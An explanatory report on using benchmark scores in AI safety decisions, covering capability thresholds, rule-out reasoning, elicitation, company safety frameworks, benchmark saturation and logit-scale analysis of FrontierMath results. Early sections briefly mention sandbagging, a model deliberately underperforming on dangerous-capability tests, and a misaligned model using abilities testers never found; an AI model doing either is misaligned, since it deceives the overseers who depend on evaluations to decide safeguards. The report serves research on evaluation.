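# Benchmark jumps and benchmark saturation as signals for AI safety decisions

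## What are benchmarks, and how do they enter decisions about AI safety?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring how well AI models perform them. The tasks may be biology exam questions, bugs to fix in real software, mathematical problems or visual puzzles. Because the tasks and scoring rule are the same for every model, researchers can compare a model's score with those of older and competing models. Developers use benchmarks to guide their research and advertise their products. Since 2023, several leading companies have also used test results to judge whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe and what safeguards it needs before release.

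In the simplest case, the score is the share of tasks that the model solves, so 120 correct answers out of 200 give 60%. Chance also affects the score. With 200 questions and a true success rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a two-point gap between two models is little evidence that one is better. Models also answer differently from one attempt to the next. Testers may report the average over several attempts or count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and the choice can change the score a great deal. A model that solves a task on 30% of independent attempts has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

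Using a benchmark score to predict how a model will perform in the real world requires assuming that the test questions are representative of real tasks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cyber security questions. The model will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but it might do much better or much worse at attacking real computers, because real attacks are not drawn from the set.

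### General benchmarks and tests for danger

Most benchmarks measure general ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, lists several in common use. They include MMLU, exam questions from dozens of subjects; GPQA, graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a quick web search; and SWE-bench, in which models fix reported problems in real software.

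A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology or cyber security. Some of these evaluations are benchmarks, such as WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that a malicious person might want in biology, chemistry or computing. Others need human participants. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and in an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without AI help. These studies take longer and cost more than automated benchmarks, but they give better evidence about what would happen outside the test.

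General benchmarks still matter for safety because they can detect gains in ability that narrow ones miss. The Frontier Model Forum describes a simple assessment based only on comparison. If a new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model its developer has already judged safe to release, the new model is presumably safe too. This works for models behind the frontier, but the most capable model yet built has no stronger predecessor for comparison, so its developer has to assess the danger more directly. The developer can test for a skill that experts consider the bottleneck to an attack. A more demanding option is to simulate a large part of the attack with harmless substitutes and measure how much the model helps.

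Developers also have different incentives on different tests. They want a high score in mathematics and will work hard to get one, but on a test for dangerous knowledge a low score is more convenient. A model that has the knowledge can still score low because it refused to answer, because the testers set it up badly, or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

### From a feared harm to a decision

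No responsible laboratory could ask volunteers to try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so developers reason about the risk indirectly, in four steps.

They start from a harm they fear, such as a handful of people with some scientific training releasing a dangerous pathogen. They then describe how capable a model would have to be to make that harm substantially more likely, and therefore to need stronger safeguards. This level of ability is called a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect.

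The third step is to find a test that is safer and easier than causing the harm. If experts believe that a lack of practical laboratory skill stops most novices, testers can check whether the model can guide a novice through a harmless laboratory procedure. The last step is the rule-out, the inference that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it failed easier tests. Under the corresponding release rule in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the company had put the required safeguards in place.

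The developer assumes that any model capable of the harm would pass the easier test. If so, a model that fails the test is incapable of the harm. A model that passes may still be incapable of it, since it might be a good laboratory tutor but of little use for everything else that an attack requires.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that there is a 10% chance that a new model has the dangerous capability. A model with the capability would pass the easier test 95% of the time. A model without it would still pass 60% of the time, because the test is easier than the harm. By Bayes' rule, a fail brings the developer's estimate down from 10% to about 1.4%:

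(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.014

A pass raises it only to about 15%. The developer learns a lot from failure and rather little from success.

### Getting the best out of a model

The 95% is the least reliable number in this example because it assumes that the testers see what the model can really do. The effort to get a model's best performance during a test is called elicitation. If careless elicitation means that a dangerous model passes only 60% of the time, as often as a harmless one, then a fail leaves the estimate unchanged at 10%.

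For example, companies train their models to decline questions about growing dangerous pathogens. If the finished model declines such a question in a test, an automatic marker may record a wrong answer even though the model could have answered correctly. Testers can get around this by testing a version without the safety training, or by training the model further on the kind of task in question.

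A model's score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test (many researchers call it scaffolding). Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. Project Naptime then tested the same model in a new harness, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts. Anyone who had used the 5% result to rule out this ability would have been badly wrong.

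Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, conclude from cases like this that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper one. They are right that a model's failure on a test doesn't prove it lacks the ability. But their claim that failure gives no strong evidence on its own seems to go too far, because the strength of the evidence depends on how often a dangerous model would fail by accident, and testers can lower that rate by getting better at drawing out what the model can do. They accept that evaluations could in principle settle the risk of human misuse if evaluators were better at this than any attacker, though they doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. They see no comparable way to settle the risk from a model that acts on its own against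 its developer's wishes, since it might use abilities that no human tester had found.

### How three developers use the results

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a policy by December 2025. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, and seven contain commitments on elicitation. Most describe the thresholds in words, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark results.

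The practice has since become part of the law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute for AI governance, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to these company policies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. The code of practice for the EU act commits its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. That last requirement is difficult to meet when the model has already passed the developer's hardest test.

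Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, originally attached compulsory safeguards to each capability level in its safety policy and promised to pause if it could not provide them. It replaced this design in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has thresholds for known and for novel chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which presents test results as evidence alongside the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it. The chief executive and a designated officer then decide whether the case is good enough. Their decision can also concern models that nobody has tested. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*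 (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared its threshold for automated AI research met because of what it expected from future models.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses a system closer to a ladder of capability levels. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the edition that METR examined in December 2025, tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, and OpenAI says its tests are designed to detect when a model reaches one. The company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing a model that reaches Critical, whether or not it plans a release. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that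 baseline is fixed, a model can meet the definition even if its rivals already offer the same help.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as of December 2025, the company sets each level by first identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. It then looks for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to take one of those paths. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. This method suits the rule-out because, if every capability in the set is necessary, showing that a model lacks any one of them rules out that path. Even thorough tests cannot rule out a path the company did not foresee.

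### Where the chain can break

This way of deciding can go wrong in two ways even when the testers are competent and honest. The first is that a score rises faster than anyone planned for. Companies test at intervals and rely on a gap in difficulty between the warning sign and the dangerous ability to give them time to prepare safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has shown this gap to be wide enough. If it is narrower than expected, a model can reach both levels between one evaluation and the next. If a single improvement produces both the warning sign and the dangerous ability, even constant testing gives no warning.

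The other is that models pass the test before they become dangerous. The developer can then no longer use the test to rule out danger, and a pass is hardly any evidence of danger either. In the invented example, a pass raised the estimate from 10% to 15%. Once harmless models pass as often as dangerous ones, a pass does not change the estimate at all. The developer can look for a harder test, which is usually slower and more expensive. It can also add safeguards without knowing whether the model needs them.

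## When is a benchmark saturated, and how quickly does it happen?

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best model scores close to the maximum, when the top models are tied, or, for a test of dangerous capabilities, when harmless models pass as easily as dangerous ones. In each case the benchmark no longer provides the information its makers wanted, but the missing information differs, and so do the consequences for safety.

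### Three senses of saturation

Many benchmarks are meant to rank models, but they can no longer do so when the top scores are so close that chance could explain the differences. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) base their definition of saturation on this failure in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. A tie matters for safety when a developer wants to clear a new model because it is weaker than one already judged safe, since a benchmark on which the two tie can't show that the new model is weaker.

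Developers also use benchmarks to track progress, and a benchmark no longer serves that purpose when the best model has no room left to improve on it. OpenAI writes in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its flagship model of September 2026, that Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, with a score of 98%. Even a far better model could gain only two more points. The highest achievable score may be below 100% if some of a benchmark's tasks are faulty.

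For a safety decision, a benchmark can saturate well below its maximum score. A developer that uses a test to rule out a dangerous capability first sets a threshold, and the test can rule out the capability only in models that score below it. Suppose experts average 40% on a set of questions about laboratory work, and a developer decides that no model below 40% could give a novice dangerous help. If a model scores 55%, the developer can no longer use the test to rule out danger from that model, even though it could still gain 45 points. This kind of saturation depends on the model and the developer as well as the test. The same developer can still rule out danger from a small model that scores 20%, and a rival that set its threshold at 70% can still use the test on the model that scores 55%.

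In each of the invented cases below, a test with a few hundred tasks is saturated in only one sense.

| Best model | Fifth-best model | Rule-out level | What the test can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 90% | Rank the top models |
| 99% | 60% | None set | Show further progress by the best model |
| 55% | 35% | 40% | Rule out danger from the best model |

On LiveBench, a regularly updated general benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues found that the five best models scored within 1.1 percentage points of each other at about 79%, well below the maximum score. They call this stagnation and formally define "saturation" as a tie near the ceiling. A stagnant benchmark can start to separate the top models again, because the tie may reflect a weakness that all current models share, and a new kind of model could pull ahead.

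A model can match human performance on a benchmark without saturating it in any of these senses. Models that have all beaten the human score may still be easy to tell apart, and the human score itself can be hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-2, for example, consists of puzzles that its makers chose to be easy for people and hard for AI systems, and its leaderboard lists humans at 100%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two people solved each one. The 100% is therefore the group's combined score. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, argues that the organisers' paper implies a human score of about 53%. If so, a model at 60% would be above the human baseline with 40 points still to gain.

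### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues turn the idea of a tie into a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the leading models are harder to separate. They start with the five best scores on a leaderboard and take the spread between the first and the fifth:

Δ = s₁ − s₅

Then they estimate how large a spread chance alone could produce. They take the usual standard error of a score, √(s(1 − s)/n), but replace the number of tasks n with a smaller effective number, n^0.5, which is the square root of n, so a benchmark with 400 tasks counts as if it had 20. The standard error of the difference between the first and fifth models is then:

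SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^0.5 )

Dividing the spread by this standard error gives a ratio, R = Δ/SE, and the index is:

S = exp(−R²)

If the five best models have identical scores, R is 0 and S is 1. A spread of one standard error gives an S of 0.37, and a spread of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

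Take a benchmark with 400 tasks on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. The effective number of tasks is 20, so:

SE = √( (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 20 ) ≈ 0.075

R = 0.02 / 0.075 ≈ 0.27

S = exp(−0.27²) ≈ 0.93

Saturation is very high. If all 400 tasks count, however, the standard error falls to 0.017, R rises to 1.19 and S drops to 0.24, which is "low" on the study's scale. The models and their answers are the same in both calculations.

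Now suppose the best model scores 99% and the fifth-best 60%. With 20 effective tasks, the standard error is 0.11 and R is about 3.5, so S is about 0.000005. The index is practically zero even though the best model has almost nothing left to solve. It correctly shows that the top five models aren't tied, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the test could still measure improvement in the best model.

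The paper formally defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically alike and are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. The index measures only the first condition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as their estimate of the ceiling, so the top model on any benchmark is automatically at the ceiling. As a result, LiveBench counts as more saturated (S = 0.99) than MATH-500 (S = 0.92), even though the best score on LiveBench is 79% and the five best models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

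Akhtar and colleagues used n^0.5 instead of the full task count because their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand. With the full counts, the largest benchmarks would have had tiny standard errors and shown almost no saturation. Some correction is reasonable because a benchmark with many near-identical tasks contains less information than its size suggests, but the square root isn't necessarily the right correction for any particular benchmark.

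Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, had a spread of 11.4 points among its five best models, an R of 1.23 and an S of 0.22, which is at the "low" end of the scale. The paper describes this as substantial separation, but by its own 95% criterion, a difference counts as real only if R is above 1.96. If all 2,500 questions were counted, R would be about 8.7, far above that threshold. The description is therefore probably right, but the index does not establish it.

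The formula also treats the two scores as independent, which is a simplification because both models attempted the same tasks. In the 400-task example, the leader solves 380 tasks and the fifth model 372. If the leader solves the same 372 and eight more, it is very probably better, because eight disagreements between equally good models would all go the same way less than 1% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.008). If the two models fail on entirely different tasks, the leader alone solves 28 and the other model alone solves 20, a difference that could easily be luck. S is 0.93 in both cases, so anyone who has each model's results on individual tasks can separate some models that look tied on a leaderboard.

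### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

To find out how common ties are, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 model cards and technical reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which mentioned 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only tests with clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards, and required tests from the developers' reports to have appeared at least five times. They then added tests to fill gaps, such as multilingual ones, and ended up with 60. Twenty-three researchers recorded each test's properties, including its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the answers were public.

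Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. In a statistical model that included all the recorded properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Saturation was higher in older benchmarks and lower in larger ones.

The result for size is partly built into the method. The number of tasks appears in the formula for S, so if two benchmarks have the same scores at the top, the one with fewer tasks gets the higher index. The practical advice still holds, because a larger test can detect smaller differences. But the finding gives little reason to think that models take longer to master large tests.

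Saturation is only weakly related to a benchmark's age. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest, and the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed benchmark, but acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. A simpler explanation is that people wrote the older tests for weaker models. For anyone planning a test, the more useful finding may be that more than two in five of the young benchmarks were already saturated.

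Many researchers hope that keeping questions secret will make a test last longer, because models cannot then memorise the answers. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, and Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. But the sample contained only four private tests, too few to support that conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 93%. Secrecy might help a great deal or not at all. A safer conclusion is that private tests can still saturate, as expected if models are really getting better at the task.

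There was little clear evidence that other features protect a benchmark from saturation. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests that require a written answer resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice tests. Expert-written tests did seem to last longer than others of similar age, though Akhtar and colleagues warn that age is still a confounding factor.

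The count of 29 saturated benchmarks depends heavily on the settings of the index. Akhtar and colleagues sort benchmarks into five saturation bands. When they counted every task at full weight, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same band. The share was 23.3% when they ignored test size and 48.3% when they used the top three models instead of the top five. Most of the others moved only to a neighbouring band, and the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence that about half of benchmarks are saturated. Giving every task full weight lowers S on every benchmark, so this setting could only reduce the count.

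A leaderboard can also omit some of the best models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, declined to run its verified evaluation on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Adding one strong model can break a tie at the top, so an index based on an incomplete list may depend more on which models were tested than on the benchmark itself.

A saturated benchmark can still be a good test. If it measures a skill well, full marks mean that models have mastered the skill, which Akhtar and colleagues count as progress. If the skill is dangerous, the same result is bad news, and a better test would only confirm it. But a poor test that has become too easy can produce the same scores as a good test of a mastered skill, which makes it hard for a developer to tell them apart.

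### How long do hard benchmarks last?

The study looked at each benchmark at one point in time, so it cannot show how long a benchmark took to become saturated. The histories of four benchmarks give some idea, but they are not a random sample. They are well known because they were hard when they were released.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ran a public competition on it until November. The best of 15,154 entries scored 24%. By December, according to ARC Prize, the best commercial model with a verified score was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. ARC Prize separately ranked systems that add software around a model to refine its answers, and the leading one was built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have almost certainly beaten 37.6% without such software.

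*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced its test in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the leading models at first solved about 9% of it. In February, OpenAI's deep research, a multi-step research agent, reached 26.6%. Sixteen months later Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests of AI models, measured 53% for Claude Fable 5, more than seven points ahead of the next model. Fable's safeguards caused a refusal or a switch to another model on 9% of the questions. Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 59.0% in Anthropic's own tests, according to a user's summary in the *System Card* thread on Hacker News, a technology forum.

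SWE-bench Verified dates from August 2024 and contains 500 human-checked software problems. Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, according to the same summary, which leaves 22 or 23 problems unsolved. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that analysed the results. Audits have found that some of the benchmark's problems have faulty tests.

Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4 was faster still. The test, run by the research institute Epoch AI, appeared in July 2025. That October, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private, or 13%, according to Epoch's model comparison, *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Less than a year later, OpenAI announced a score of 98% for Astra. LLM Reference, a site that collects results, shows a top score of 100% on its *FrontierMath Tier 4* page and lists an Epoch run of GPT-6.1 Sol, dated 29 September 2026, in first place.

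| Benchmark | Launch | Best score and date | Time since launch | Changes to the tasks | Source for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 37.6% (best commercial model, without refinement software), December 2025 | 8 months | No revision known | ARC Prize |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 59.0%, June 2026 | 16 months | Over 3,000 questions at first, later 2,500 | Hacker News |
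| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 95.5%, June 2026 | 22 months | Still 500 tasks, some of them faulty | Hacker News |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 100%, September 2026 | 14 months | 12 problems corrected and 7 removed in June 2026 | LLM Reference |

Only FrontierMath Tier 4 and SWE-bench Verified had reached or come close to full marks by the dates in the table. The other two figures show how old the benchmarks were rather than how long they took to saturate, so an average of all four would be meaningless. Difficulty for humans was a poor guide to which test would saturate first. Tier 4 contains mathematics that few people in the world could do, and models finished it in 14 months. Humanity's Last Exam was half a year older than Tier 4, but models had still not earned about two-fifths of its marks in June 2026. It could also still separate the leading models, since a seven-point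 lead on a test of that size is more than four standard errors if every question counts.

Early and late scores are not strictly comparable because the tasks changed, but the changes are too small to explain the rise. Scale AI, one of the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, says the final 2,500 questions came from a public set of 2,700, after community feedback and the removal of questions that a web search could answer. Removing those questions should have made the exam harder for an agent that searches the web.

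FrontierMath needs more care because its revision affected 19 of the original 50 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A very generous estimate of GPT-5 Pro's score on the revised test assumes that it failed all seven problems Epoch later removed and would have solved the corrected versions of the other 12. That gives 18 out of 41, or 44%. Even from that starting point, the best score more than doubled in less than a year. The test is also small, with each problem worth more than two percentage points, so 98% and 100% differ by a single problem.

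These periods leave time for only a few company risk reviews. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 13% to 98% in eleven months, during which Anthropic would publish two to four Risk Reports at intervals of three to six months. A developer that relied on a test like this would have had to start work on a replacement while its best model was still failing most of the problems.

For general abilities, new benchmarks do seem to replace saturated ones. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, a report on the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, compares the leading models on newer tests. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%, so all three have room to improve.

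A benchmark can stop being useful for ruling out danger well before it is saturated. None of the four benchmarks in the table tests for danger, but they show how much the choice of threshold matters. If a developer had treated any score below 50% on Humanity's Last Exam as proof that a model was safe, it could no longer have used that rule to clear the leading models by June 2026, even though the test still ranked those models well and the best of them still could not answer about 1,000 of its questions.

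## Why can steady progress look like a jump and then disappear from view?

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 13% to 98% in eleven months. Steady improvement can look like a sudden change in the models because a percentage score can't go below 0% or above 100%, while ability has no such limits. Equal gains in ability therefore change the score a little near 0%, a lot around 50% and hardly at all near 100%.

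### From ability to score

Educational testers dealt with this problem long before AI researchers did. Their method, item response theory, separates the ability of the person taking a test from the difficulty of each question. In its simplest version, the probability p of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability, θ, and difficulty, b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied the theory to AI, with tasks such as computer games as the questions and AI systems as the candidates. If a system's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of success. Rearranging the formula gives:

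ln( p / (1 − p) ) = θ − b

The left-hand side is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success, which has no upper or lower limit. A gain of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, wherever the model started.

Suppose each new model from a company is 2 logits better than the last, and all tasks on a benchmark are equally difficult.

| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Score | Gain over previous model |
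|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | n/a |
| −3 | 5% | 4 points |
| −1 | 27% | 22 points |
| 1 | 73% | 46 points |
| 3 | 95% | 22 points |
| 5 | 99% | 4 points |

Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress was slow at first, sped up sharply halfway and then nearly stopped. A developer that rules out danger below 50% could see a score of 27% and think it was far from that threshold, but at this pace its next model would score 73%.

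Real scores follow this shape fairly well. Epoch AI has published many models' scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, alongside their values on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

| Model | Capability index | Score on OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 122 | 1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129 | 6% |
| o1-preview | 135 | 31% |
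| o3-mini (high) | 140 | 77% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 150 | 91% |

Between o1-preview and o3-mini, the index rose six points and the benchmark score rose 46 percentage points. From o3-mini to GPT-5, the index rose nine points, but the score rose only 14 percentage points. Epoch computes the index by fitting logistic curves to benchmark scores, including these, so the method partly produces the S-shape. But the index also depends on 38 other benchmarks, so the scores on this one could have failed to follow an S-shape when plotted against it.

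The fit is much looser for individual models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason both had an index of about 136, yet they scored 22% and 51%. In the steep part of the curve, a modest advantage in one kind of task adds many points, so a specialised model can score much higher on a benchmark without being more capable in general. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method behind the index, acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a single number cannot fully describe a model's abilities.

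Equal steps in logits also have a limited meaning. Ho and colleagues point out that multiplying every ability and difficulty by the same number, and adjusting the slopes of the curves to match, would fit the data just as well. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) makes the more general point that the choice of scale for any hidden trait is arbitrary. Two gains of 2 logits multiply the odds of success by the same amount, but they needn't be equally useful or dangerous. Logits are a good way to check whether an apparent jump comes from the limits of the percentage scale, but they can't prove that progress is steady regardless of the scale chosen.

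### Plateaus in the middle of a test

In the table of equal steps, every task was equally hard. In practice tasks vary in difficulty, so Ho and colleagues give each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. A wide spread of difficulties makes the curve shallow, so the benchmark can distinguish models over a wide range of ability. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, and Epoch AI expects these benchmarks to saturate quickly.

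An uneven spread of task difficulty can hide progress even when the score is far from 0% or 100%. If half of a benchmark's tasks have a difficulty of −4 and half have a difficulty of +4, a model that improves from an ability of −1.5 to 1.5 solves most of the easy tasks and fails most of the hard ones both before and after the improvement. Its score rises only from 46% to 54%. If every task had a difficulty of 0, the same improvement would raise the score from 18% to 82%.

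In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of the tasks in 25 popular benchmarks and found that gaps like this are common. For most of the benchmarks, they ran 12 models of very different ability on every task, up to 32 times each. For tests of AI agents, they used published results. They then placed each benchmark's tasks on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measured the widest stretch that contained none. They prove that if a model improves only within that stretch, then in the worst case a statistical test would detect the improvement no more often than it would raise a false alarm, however many times the benchmark is repeated.

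That worst case is harsher than the simple logistic model, in which a more able AI system does at least slightly better on every task. Still, in 10 of the 25 benchmarks, task difficulties were on average at least a tenth of the scale away from an even spread. Filling the gaps may take little work. When Sun and colleagues rewrote tasks to fill them, adding three tasks per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

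### Why full marks reveal so little

Near the ceiling, chance also makes it hard to tell how able a model is. If a model has a probability p of solving each of n equally difficult tasks, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To convert this into an error in ability, one needs to know how fast the score changes as ability changes. Differentiating the logistic formula gives that slope:

dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

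Dividing the error in the score by the slope gives the standard error of the ability estimate:

SE(θ) = √(p(1 − p)/n) / (p(1 − p)) = 1 / √(n p(1 − p))

As p approaches 100%, the score varies less from one run to the next, but the curve of score against ability flattens faster than this variation shrinks, so the estimate of ability becomes less precise.

On a test with 43 tasks, the size of the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, the standard error is about 0.3 logits at a score of 50% and about 1.0 at 42 out of 43. Reducing it to 0.3 at the higher score would take roughly 470 tasks of the same difficulty, eleven times as many.

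The formula gives no finite estimate when a model solves every task, because the logit of 100% is infinite. The score then gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. A model with a true success rate of p solves all 43 tasks with probability p⁴³, which falls to 5% when p is about 93%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore at least 93%, which puts the model at least 2.6 logits above the difficulty of the tasks. Its true rate could be anywhere from there to a level at which it fails one such task in a million, or even higher.

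This also means the order of models at the ceiling is close to meaningless. GPT-6.1 Sol is one problem ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence", and Sol scored one point below Astra on Artificial Analysis's broader index.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 on the logit scale

Tier 4 scores have covered almost the whole curve. The best score was about 5% when Epoch released the test in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) that also gives the three latest scores in the table below. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% that October, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% from the months before the correction. Epoch scores models on the problems it keeps private, originally 48 and now 41.

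| Model | Problem set | Score | Ability (logits) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | Original | About 5% | −2.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | −1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 90.2% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | 3.7 | 1.0 |

The logits here measure ability relative to the average problem, as if all the problems were equally hard. Percentages can be misleading near the top of the scale. Fable 5 solved three more problems than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra solved three more than Fable 5. Each gain is about 7 percentage points, but the first corresponds to 0.6 logits and the second to 1.5. Astra's 1.5-logit lead over Fable 5 is very uncertain, at only about 1.3 standard errors. A more exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.9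 to 7.4 logits for Astra's ability.

The idea that a model has some probability of solving each problem also fits Epoch AI's two evaluations of GPT-5 Pro, one through the web app and one through Epoch's own harness. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four were the same, so it solved eight different problems across the two runs.

The largest rise in the published scores, from 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro to 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, may be overstated because Epoch corrected or removed 19 problems between the two results. If errors had made all 19 impossible to answer correctly, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of about 30 sound problems, or 60%, and the gain from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks from 2.1 logits to about 1.2. The same adjustment raises GPT-5 Pro's score to about 20% and makes the gain from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro about 1.8 logits, so the rise from 38% to 83% would be the smaller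 of the two gains. The assumption is extreme, since models may have received credit on some of the faulty problems, but the example shows that the raw scores are not enough to establish a burst of progress.

A test is equally uninformative at the bottom of its scale. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. A zero gives only an upper bound on ability. For instance, a model that solves none of 48 problems could still have a true success rate of 6%, although a model with that rate would score zero only about 5% of the time. A 2-logit improvement would raise its rate to about 32%. The same improvement would raise a model with a true rate of 0.25%, which could also have scored zero, to only about 2%.

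Ho and colleagues therefore suspect that their difficulty estimates are too high for the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. Human experts may also overestimate difficulty. According to QbitAI, Epoch once wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. By September 2026, models had solved every problem on the test at least once.

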